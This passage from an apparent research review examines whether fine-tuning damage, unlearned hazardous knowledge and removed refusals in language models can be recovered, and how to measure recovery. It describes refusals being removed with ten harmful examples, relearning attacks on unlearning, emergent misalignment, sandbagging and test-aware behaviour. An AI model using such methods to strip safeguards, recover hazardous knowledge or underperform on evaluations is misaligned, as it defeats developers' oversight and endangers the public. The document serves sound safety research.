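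### How far the damage is removable

HyperRepair adds a correction without removing any part of the update, so it can't show where the damage is. The case that the damage is in a removable part of the update depends mainly on DG-Hard and how it compares with simpler edits.

Abro and Tahir compared DG-Hard with interpolation after adjusting both to halve the length of Qwen's Winogrande update. Interpolation repaired slightly more of the damage, bringing GSM8K to 91.1% and ARC to 81.7%, compared with 90.3% and 75.3% for DG-Hard. DG-Hard kept much more of the incidental gains, with 87.1% on HellaSwag against 60.9% for interpolation, which supports the idea that the strong terms contain most of what fine-tuning improved. Because interpolation shrinks all the terms equally and repaired at least as much damage, the comparison doesn't support the idea that the damage lies mainly in the weak terms.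 When Palit and colleagues removed only the strongest term from each update in OLMo 2 1B, many old facts returned, so strong terms can cause damage too.

There is better evidence that some damage lies in particular layers. Fine-tuning on Winogrande had lowered Qwen's GSM8K score to 57.1%. Filtering the updates to the attention layers only raised it to 58.5%, but filtering two of the three matrices in each MLP block raised it to 87.6%. After the MLP filtering, the whole update still had 78% of its original length. The researchers ran this test on only one model with severe damage. They also didn't try shrinking the same MLP updates without filtering them, so the choice of layers may matter more than the choice of terms.

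An edit may fail to remove damage even when its source is known. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied the output embeddings, the weights that turn a model's final state into a score for each token. When a token rarely appears in the new data, training keeps pushing its score down, and the Adam optimiser enlarges these small but consistent changes. In five settings, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients, mostly those of rare tokens, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on old text. Editing the shifted embeddings after training, however, recovered less than 5%. The rest of the network may have adapted to the shift, in which case restoring the embeddings alone would not be enough.

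The storage limits that Marek and colleagues studied suggest that some of the damage is overwriting. No filter can separate this damage from the new skill, because restoring the old values removes what replaced them. To test whether an edit recovers hidden knowledge or copies it back from the weights before fine-tuning, one could teach a model invented facts, then fine-tune it until a relearning test no longer detects them. If DG-Hard still restored the facts, they would almost certainly have come from those earlier weights.

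## Return of knowledge and refusals that training had removed

Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as facts that could help someone make a weapon, while leaving the rest of the model intact. Fine-tuning can also cause unwanted losses, such as weakening a model's refusal of harmful requests. Easy recovery helps a developer who notices weakened refusals and wants to repair them. It also means that anyone able to fine-tune the model may be able to restore the hazardous knowledge, and a developer who has published the weights can't recall them.

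### Retraining on some removed facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

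I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much removed knowledge remains in a real model's weights, so the researchers estimated it with a relearning test. They divided each set of removed facts into five groups of 157, retrained the unlearned model on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, so that a correct answer in the fifth group would have to come from knowledge still in the weights rather than from the retraining questions.

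Three of the sets contained facts from pre-training: dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and questions related to cyber-attacks and biological weapons. The fourth contained invented people's birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts, one disturbs its activations on unwanted text, and one trains it on wrong answers.

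For facts from pre-training, the "recovery rate" was at least 88% with every method. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Like the ratio that Tang and colleagues report for HyperRepair, it doesn't account for how far the score had fallen. If the original model scored 80% on four-choice questions like these, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%.

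The invented birthdays were harder to recover. The recovery rate was still high for the method that disturbs activations, but below 35% for the other two. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays in the same way, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close to the control's score, which means almost nothing came back.

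The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a shallower way that is easier to undo. If so, anyone who tests unlearning on newly taught facts will overrate their methods. The evidence comes from one dataset, though, and small flaws in it have changed the result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the removed information.

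The researchers also tried the test on a model they knew still stored the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unwanted birthdays and was 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the unwanted birthdays to 83%. The test can detect hidden facts, but the gap between 83% and 98% suggests it misses some. It could miss many more if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

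The retraining questions came from the same set of removed facts, so the result applies to someone who already has much of the removed material. The method also doesn't work for skills such as programming, where practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

### Reversible and irreversible unlearning

Harsher unlearning can prevent recovery, but it also tends to destroy other abilities. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies unlearning by whether the removed knowledge returns and whether the model also loses what it was meant to keep. Ideally, the model permanently loses only the unwanted knowledge.

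The experiment used Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, and tested it on scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the text to remove and 65.5% on the text to keep. The first two rows below show one unlearning method at two learning rates, after 100 removal requests. The other two show a method that changes only the most influential weights.

| Unlearning | Relearning data | Removed text, before and after relearning | Kept text, before and after relearning | Recovery fraction, removed text |
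|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The removed text | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 1.02 |
| Harsh | The removed text | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 0.03 |
| Selective | Half of the kept text | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% | 0.22 |
| Selective, higher learning rate | Unrelated text | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% | 0.07 |

The effects of the moderate run were fully reversible, although they looked like a complete collapse. The researchers found that prompting, jailbreaks and reducing the precision of the weights did not restore models in this state, so the failure of all three is weak evidence of erasure.

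However, the first row doesn't show how much knowledge had survived, because the model relearned the text used to test it. Some models exceeded their original accuracy, reaching up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning strengthens useful features, but the extra training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

The researchers describe the selective runs as "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" matters because they withheld the removed text from the relearning data in these runs, while in their main experiments as little as 10% of that text was enough to restore performance. The selective method also left the model with roughly a third to a half of its original accuracy on the removed text, and lowered its accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points on the text it was meant to keep.

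Xu and colleagues propose a way to predict recovery before relearning. They measure how far each layer's average activations have moved from those of the original model along the two main directions of variation, then average this distance over the layers. On the removed text, the distance was about 133 after harsh unlearning and 11.5 after moderate unlearning, and the moderately unlearned model recovered better. But the distance was 11.8 in the first selective run, where relearning on kept text restored little. That model may have recovered less than the moderately unlearned one because their relearning data differed. The researchers limit the prediction to comparisons that use the same kind and amount of relearning data.

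### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Two models can give almost the same answers while one retains far more of a removed ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with models of about 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on only English, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

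The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. They found the same pattern in models trained on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can make unlearning last because a fresh network copies the unlearned model's behavior without its weights. Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods, and for all three the copy relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than the unlearned model did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The copy also reproduces any flaws in the unlearning. In the arithmetic tests, the least successful method left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its copy resisted relearning less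 than the other copies did.

Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned weights only partly before distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. At α = 0 the weights do not change, and at α = β = 1 the network starts again from random weights. A higher α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the wanted abilities. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

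The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a released model with about two billion weights. Partial damage and distillation slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by an average of 4.88%. Other methods balanced resistance to relearning against general knowledge about as well. Lee and colleagues think they distilled the model on too little text, equal to only 0.015% of its pre-training data. Their longest relearning runs on the small models lasted 500 steps, so the results don't show what happens under much longer retraining.

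### Leaving the material out of pre-training

A model can't recover knowledge that it never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on biology that might be misused, then pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. Even a filter that used a second model to review suspicious documents needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

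The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The researchers contrast this with earlier safeguards added after pre-training, which others had undone within several hundred steps. In Deeb and Roger's test, the model made at most six passes through 628 questions. At a guess of 100 tokens per question, that is less than 400,000 tokens, or about 1/800 as much text. The difference is large, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the two studies used different models and tests.

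Even this result has limits. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the public test of hazardous biology, or 33% after correcting for guessing among the four options. They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a test that doesn't show the options. A larger model with much more hazardous knowledge might be harder to protect, because any documents that slip through a filter could teach it more.

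Filtering also didn't stop models from answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's activations on unwanted topics, prevented this. None of the defences withstood a test that combined retraining with information supplied in the prompt.

The researchers added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting them to make the true facts harder to learn. Instead, the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the models became better at exploiting clues in the questions. A higher score after relearning could likewise come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge.

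### Loss and return of refusals

Refusals can disappear and return with very little training. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* measured the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, by the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on ten examples lowered the model's score from 100% to 0%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the damaged model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model. Ten passes through these examples raised the score to about 99%, a recovery fraction of 0.99. As in their biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues find it implausible that the small amount of training that damaged the model could erase what it had learned, since safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples.

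The quick return fits this view but isn't conclusive without a control, because refusing is simple enough that a model with no safety training might also learn it from ten examples. The score also covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. Testing the repaired model on safe requests too, as Abro and Tahir did for their weight edits, would show whether it could again tell harmful requests from safe ones.

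A developer who only wants the safeguard back may not care whether the model recovered its earlier ability to refuse or learned it again. The distinction matters more in practice for hazardous knowledge, because someone who has to teach a model the facts must already have them. A safeguard that ten examples can restore is not necessarily robust, since ten examples also removed it. Easy repair helps only if the developer discovers the damage and still controls the model.

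### Reversing misalignment that spread from narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may suggest crimes when a user asks how to make money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse it with a small amount of good data.

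The researchers measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 prompts that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After 35 steps of training on secure code, 0.1% of answers counted as misaligned, which they attribute to a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, the figure was 0.5%. The number of training examples is uncertain, because the paper gives both 120 and 200, and 35 steps of four examples each would make 140.

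The model's general behaviour therefore recovered even when the new data had nothing to do with code. Health advice did less to correct the original fault, and by the end of training the model repaired with it was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour decreased, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

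"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" explains how misalignment spread beyond the fine-tuning task by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters in pre-training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code made this feature more active. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. On this account, the narrow training strengthened a character the model had already learned to imitate, which would explain why so little good data was needed to weaken it again.

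*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting single features returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. Adjusting them in the opposite direction raised the rate in aligned models to as much as 62%.

A model can behave well on a test even if these features aren't back to normal. Wang and colleagues mixed bad data into correct training data. At 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. A check of a repaired model should therefore include its internal features as well as its answers.

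### Drift back towards pre-training behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety training is fragile because models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to their pre-training behaviour. They use "resistance" for a model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment training. They use "rebound" for the finding that the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster it returns to that behaviour when later training pushes it back.

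Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since better prediction allows shorter encoding. Let D₁ be the large pre-training dataset, D₂ the much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that disturbs the model. Their theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two datasets, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If pre-training used a trillion tokens and alignment 100 million, k is 10,000, so the disturbance damages the fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, in which the same force stretches the weaker spring further. (The formula they print for γ gives better compression a higher value, although their text treats lower values as better, so it probably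 contains a sign error.)

The theorem applies to a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. In a joint mixture, ten examples would have almost no influence beside 100,000 safety examples and a vast pre-training dataset, yet ten were enough to remove Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. Ten more restored them, moving the model away from its pre-training behaviour again. The scores were too close to their limits of 0% and 100% to compare the two directions precisely, but the experiment shows no strong resistance to realignment.

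Experiments by Ji and colleagues provide more direct support. They report that performance fell quickly under further fine-tuning, then more slowly once the model was close to its pre-training behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the theory to individual training examples, cites Ji and colleagues' finding that training a model back towards its unaligned state gave a lower loss than training it forwards.

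Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive even to random changes in its weights. This sensitivity could partly explain why safety training is easier to damage after more pre-training, even if the model has no tendency to return to its old behaviour. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to measure whether a disturbed model moves closer to its pre-trained version or merely further from its aligned one.

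Deeb and Roger's results fit the idea of elasticity, since knowledge from pre-training returned more readily than birthdays taught by fine-tuning. A result from O'Brien and colleagues also fits. They continued training their models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology, and circuit breaking quickly stopped suppressing hazardous knowledge in the models pre-trained on unfiltered data. Scores on hazardous biology did not change for the models pre-trained on filtered data, as expected if further training can bring back only what pre-training had taught.

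## Separating real non-monotone recovery from measurement error

In the earlier example, the model's score falls from 60% to 30% during fine-tuning, rises to 52% and ends at 45%. This counts as a non-monotone recovery only if the final 7-point fall is real. If the test had 200 questions, drawn afresh for each checkpoint, the fall is only 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of the error from testing on a limited number of questions), so it could easily be chance. With 500 questions the ratio is 2.2, which is fairly convincing unless someone picked the 52% because it was the highest score on the curve.

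### Sampling error and the best of ten checkpoints

Suppose a model can answer a share p of all questions of some kind, and a test contains N of them chosen at random. The standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p · (1 − p) / N)

At 50% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one score in three differs from the true value by more than that. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

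Choosing a checkpoint by its score biases the estimate of how good it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 3.4 points. The lowest will be too low by the same amount on average, so a flat curve will appear to span almost 7 points. The middle score of any three neighbours also has a two-in-three chance of being the highest or lowest of the three, so the ten scores will contain more than five reversals on average.

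Measurement error can make a model appear to recover when it has not. Suppose a model's true score falls from 60% to 50% and stays there for ten checkpoints. The lowest measured score will be about 46.6%, and a typical final score of 50% then gives a recovery fraction of about 0.26.

A simple remedy is to choose the turning points using half of the questions and measure the scores on the other half. The errors in the second half didn't affect the choice, so they don't bias the scores at the chosen checkpoints. The standard error is larger, though, because each score is measured on half as many questions.

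### Comparing checkpoints on the same questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two sources of error in a score, data noise from the particular questions sampled and prediction noise from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. When all checkpoints answer the same questions, much of the data noise cancels, because an unusually hard set lowers every score. The paper finds that models with similar accuracy tend to do similarly on individual questions, and that comparing them question by question can reveal differences several times smaller.

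Only the questions whose result changed matter in this comparison. If a checkpoint has lost L questions since an earlier one and gained G,

z = (L − G) / √(L + G)

If chance alone were responsible, each changed question would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and z would be above 2 or below -2 about 5% of the time. The table shows three ways a score on 500 questions can fall by 4 points.

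| Questions lost | Questions gained | Fall in average score | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 4 points | 3.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 4 points | 2.0 |
| 130 | 110 | 4 points | 1.3 |

The bottom row is close to what two unrelated models near 50% accuracy would produce, so pairing has almost no advantage there. The middle row is borderline, since the exact probability of a split this lopsided is 5.7%. The evidence is weaker still if someone searched the checkpoints to find that pair. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and correcting for all of them raises the threshold for z from about 2 to about 3.3.

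The formula also assumes that the model's answers change independently. Answers to questions about the same passage often change together, and so do answers to yes/no questions when a model starts to favour "yes". In such cases, the effective number of questions is smaller than the number on the test.

### Variation between checkpoints and training runs

A paired comparison can show that two checkpoints differ, but the difference might not recur in another training run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by training 20 models with a billion weights each. Ten differed only in their random starting weights, and the other ten only in the order of the training data.

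Measuring both kinds of variation took a lot of compute, so the researchers instead took the last few checkpoints of a single run and divided the standard deviation of their scores by the mean. Benchmarks on which this figure was high also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). A developer who has only one run can therefore use it to get a rough idea of which benchmarks are unstable, but not to tell whether a particular rise and fall would happen again.

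Over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, spanned 1.7 points. If each checkpoint had answered a fresh set of about 1,200 questions, the size of the benchmark, sampling error alone would have spread the scores over about 6 points. Neighbouring checkpoints tested on the same questions clearly make errors that are far from independent, so the 3.4-point error estimate is too pessimistic for this curve. But these checkpoints came from the end of pre-training, and scores may vary more during fine-tuning, when the weights are adapting to new data.

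Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't always make its score curve smoother. Heineman and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which scores have little sampling error but vary a lot from one checkpoint to the next. A drop on such a benchmark may be real for that checkpoint and still be very weak evidence about the direction of training.

Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces this variation. When the researchers used partly trained models to predict how the finished ones would rank, a moving average did better than a single checkpoint at almost every stage. Averaging helps with a slow trend, but it would flatten the short drops that matter for recovery.

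Another option is to score the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of marking its answer right or wrong. The researchers expressed this probability in bits per byte of answer text, then divided the spread between models trained on different data by the variation between checkpoints. This scoring raised the ratio from 6.6 to 44.8 for ARC-Challenge and from 2.0 to 41.8 for MBPP, a set of programming problems. A smoother curve makes a reversal easier to see, but the accuracy curve is still needed because the correct answer can become more probable while a wrong one still ranks above it.

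### Drops that fall between evaluations

Noise can make scores appear to reverse when the model's ability hasn't, and testing too rarely can miss a real reversal. When tests are 1,000 steps apart, a drop that lasts 300 steps has a 30% chance of containing a test. Palit and colleagues found a collapse, recovery and erosion in their Transformers, but testing every 500 steps would have shown only a decline. The medical pre-training runs were scored every 5 billion tokens, so we can't tell how deep the first drop went or when it ended.

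Sparse testing overestimates the lowest score, while taking the minimum of many noisy scores underestimates it. These errors bias the recovery fraction in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### Losses and gains behind an average

An average score can also stay steady when gains on some questions offset losses on others, so Harmon and colleagues (ICLR 2026) count both question by question. Their count showed moderate forgetting between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 Coder, a version trained further on code, although the fall in average scores suggested little.

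To allow for lucky guesses on questions with k options, the researchers subtract

expected lucky losses = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] · (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are the two accuracies. The first factor is the share of questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards.

The formula subtracts too little when the model guesses on mostly the same questions both times. Suppose a model knows 73.3% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, scoring 80%. If it retakes the test with no training in between, it will guess right and then wrong on 5% of the questions. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, so 3.7% of the questions look forgotten and another 3.7% look newly learned. The paper's own example also mistakenly gives a corrected loss of about 6% for a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-choice test, but the formula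 gives 8%.

Harmon and colleagues also sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so a question that a model gets right seven times out of ten could be counted as lost even if the model hadn't changed. Having the same checkpoint answer every question twice would measure how many losses arise this way.

These errors inflate both losses and gains, so the true losses are probably smaller than the reported ones. This strengthens the study's conclusion that ordinary post-training causes fairly little forgetting, but weakens its claim that averages conceal a lot.

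The answer format also had a large effect. Models trained further on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the researchers gave them the chat-style prompts used for instruction-tuned models. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. Some models trained on code reasoning answered with a number from the options instead of the required letter. If a model follows the required format at some points in training and not at others, its scores will rise and fall even if its knowledge doesn't change.

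### Problems solved earlier and failed at the end

The most striking claim about question-level reversals comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and saved eight checkpoints per run. Their "temporal forgetting score" is the share of test questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final one did not. On their three main benchmarks it ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. (The abstract describes these as shares of the final errors, but by the paper's definition they are shares of all questions.)

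The score uses the best checkpoint for each question separately, with seven attempts from the earlier checkpoints and only one from the final checkpoint. Adding checkpoints can raise the score but never lower it. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the first seven checkpoints, so a problem solved once by accident counts the same as one solved seven times in a row and then lost.

The last two rows of the table are calculations for imaginary models whose ability never changes.

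| Model | Test | Final checkpoint correct | Ever correct | Temporal forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 79.8% | 86.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | GPQA | 25.3% | 81.4% | 56.1% |
| Always solves 58% of problems, solves 32% half the time, never solves 10% | Open answers | 74% | 89.9% | 15.9% |
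| Guesses at random | Four options | 25% | 90% | 65% |

GPQA has four options per question, and the highest final accuracy in the six runs was 33.8%. Random guessing at eight checkpoints would produce a temporal forgetting score of 65%, above all the reported GPQA scores, which range from 38.9% to 56.1%. The largest scores in the paper, which are on GPQA, are therefore not evidence of forgotten reasoning.

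Guessing can't explain the results on MATH-500, where the model has to write out an answer. But the fourth row describes a hypothetical model that neither learns nor forgets, and its figures almost exactly match those for Qwen2.5-7B. The score therefore can't distinguish problems that a model has lost the ability to solve from problems that it solves about half the time. The real model did improve during training, from 53.2% to 73.8%, so the hypothetical model doesn't describe how it behaved.

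Li and colleagues tried to limit random variation by always taking the model's most probable next token, which makes a single checkpoint's answers repeatable. But a tiny change in the weights between checkpoints can alter one early token in a long solution and everything after it, so answers to problems the model can barely solve can still switch between right and wrong.

Their experiments with repeated answers are better evidence that ability changes between checkpoints. They compared 64 attempts per problem by the final checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B with 64 attempts spread over all eight checkpoints. Spreading the attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by more than 4 on AIME 2025. If every checkpoint had the same chance of solving each problem, spreading the attempts would have made no difference.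 Some of the changes in ability must therefore be real, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems.

Even this doesn't show that the model lost solutions it had reliably known. The earlier checkpoints may have produced more varied answers, and so occasionally hit on a solution that the final one never tried. Each checkpoint's 64 answers per problem could settle much of this, since they give a success rate with a standard error of at most about 6 percentage points. Researchers could use half of the answers to pick the best checkpoint for each problem, then use the other half to check whether that checkpoint's success rate was really higher than the final one's.

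### A below-chance drop in Pythia-160M

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a reversal with much stronger support. It occurs during ordinary pre-training, so it isn't an example of fine-tuning damage or recovery from it.

The model has to complete a sentence that mentions one person once and another twice. For example, if Mary and John are in a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". An answer counts as correct if the model scores the right name higher than the other, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy began near 50%. In Pythia-160M, with 160 million weights, it dropped to 31.7% at training step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. The larger Pythia models with 410 million and a billion weights showed the same pattern.

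Over the same period, the model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Someone tracking only the overall loss would not have seen that this ability was getting worse.

The drop passed several checks that have not been applied to most recovery curves. It appeared in all nine additional runs, which varied the random seed, the data order or the starting weights, and the lowest accuracy in each run was between 14.7% and 36.3%. To rule out selection bias, the researchers found the lowest checkpoint with one set of names and tested it with another. With both new names and new sentence templates, accuracy was 34.2%. When each name was two tokens long and was scored as a whole, accuracy at step 2,000 was 7.5%.

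The timing of the drop also fits the order in which attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) develop. Early in training, some heads already copy the repeated name, while the head that later suppresses it does almost nothing. When the researchers put only that head's trained weights into the model from when its accuracy was lowest, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. They don't know why copying develops first.

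At the lowest point, the model had come to give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. But for almost 99% of the sentences, the most probable next word was neither name, so the model would rarely have written either.

The public Pythia checkpoints from this period are 1,000 steps apart. If they were 10,000 steps apart, the drop would probably have gone unnoticed. A separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps reached its lowest accuracy at step 2,850, not 2,000. Because the low points fall at different steps, averaging runs like these step by step would make the drop look shallower and longer than it is in any of them, so researchers should examine each run's curve before combining them.

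### The minimum record for a non-monotone recovery

To show that a recovery is non-monotone, researchers have to establish both the rise from the lowest score and the later fall, which requires repeated training runs with different seeds. They can use one run to locate the peak and the others to test whether the score at that stage is higher than at the end. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, five further runs would all show a fall by chance about 3% of the time. Choosing a new peak in each run would invalidate the test, because no later score can be higher than a run's own maximum.

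Checkpoints have to be frequent enough that several fall within each phase, especially just after the new training begins, when the collapses in small models were fastest. Nobody knows in advance how long each phase will last, so it makes sense to save checkpoints often, test a subset first, and later test the ones in between wherever the curve seems to change direction.

Researchers should test every checkpoint on the same questions and keep the result for each question, not just the average. They can then count the questions lost (right to wrong) and gained (wrong to right) between the lowest point and the peak, and between the peak and the end. In the example at the start of this section, a fall from 52% to 45% on 500 questions is a net loss of 35 questions. With 55 lost and 20 gained, z is 4.0, compared with 2.2 if the pairing is ignored.

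The prompt, decoding method and answer-extraction rule must also stay the same across checkpoints. A model can still drift from the required format, so evaluators should report the share of responses that could not be scored. Comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, as in the Pythia study, gives a second curve that doesn't depend on how the model phrases its reply. If only the curve from generated answers reverses, the reversal is more likely to reflect a change in format than a change in capability.

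## What a single checkpoint can support in a safety claim

Few training runs leave such a detailed record, and many safety claims rest on tests of one checkpoint. The support those tests give depends on the claim. A developer may claim that a model can't do something dangerous, that training has removed a dangerous ability, or that further training has restored safe behaviour. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can study it, and claim that it misbehaves for the reason they give and not because the training damaged it.

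### Four claims and the evidence each needs

If a checkpoint completes a simulated cyber-attack, it can do so under the conditions of the test. A failure is weaker evidence for a claim of inability, because the checkpoint may only have needed a better prompt, better tools or more computation. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example from May 2026. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

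The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence takes 59 straight failures, and an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once against a model with that rate. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the areas for which the company was still developing evaluations.

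A claim that training removed an ability needs a score from before that training, because the model may never have had the ability. It also needs a search for hidden knowledge, such as a relearning test. A low score on the final checkpoint supports only the claim that the model doesn't show the ability when prompted in the usual way.

To claim that training restored safe behaviour, a developer needs scores for the original, damaged and repaired checkpoints on the same test, which must be able to detect the fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures, so passing those evaluations again would have been no evidence of a repair. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved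 the model's alignment and added monitoring before it restored limited access. If the model then caused fewer problems, the monitoring might be part of the reason.

Behaviour on a test can also differ from behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reported that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its absolute figures differed from those in real use.

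A test of a deliberately misaligned research model can show that the bad behaviour occurs, but not why. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce similar results. In Abro and Tahir's tests, training on data unrelated to safety weakened refusals. In one of Jin and colleagues' runs, a model's safety score fell sharply, but some of the apparent change in its values could have come from its failure to give usable answers.

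Researchers need a control model, trained for just as long on similar data but without the training they suspect of causing the behavior. Suppose they teach a model to hide its mistakes from users, and it does so in 40% of test cases, while the control does so in 15%. They can attribute at most 25 percentage points to what they taught the model, and even that assumes both models lost about the same amount of general ability.

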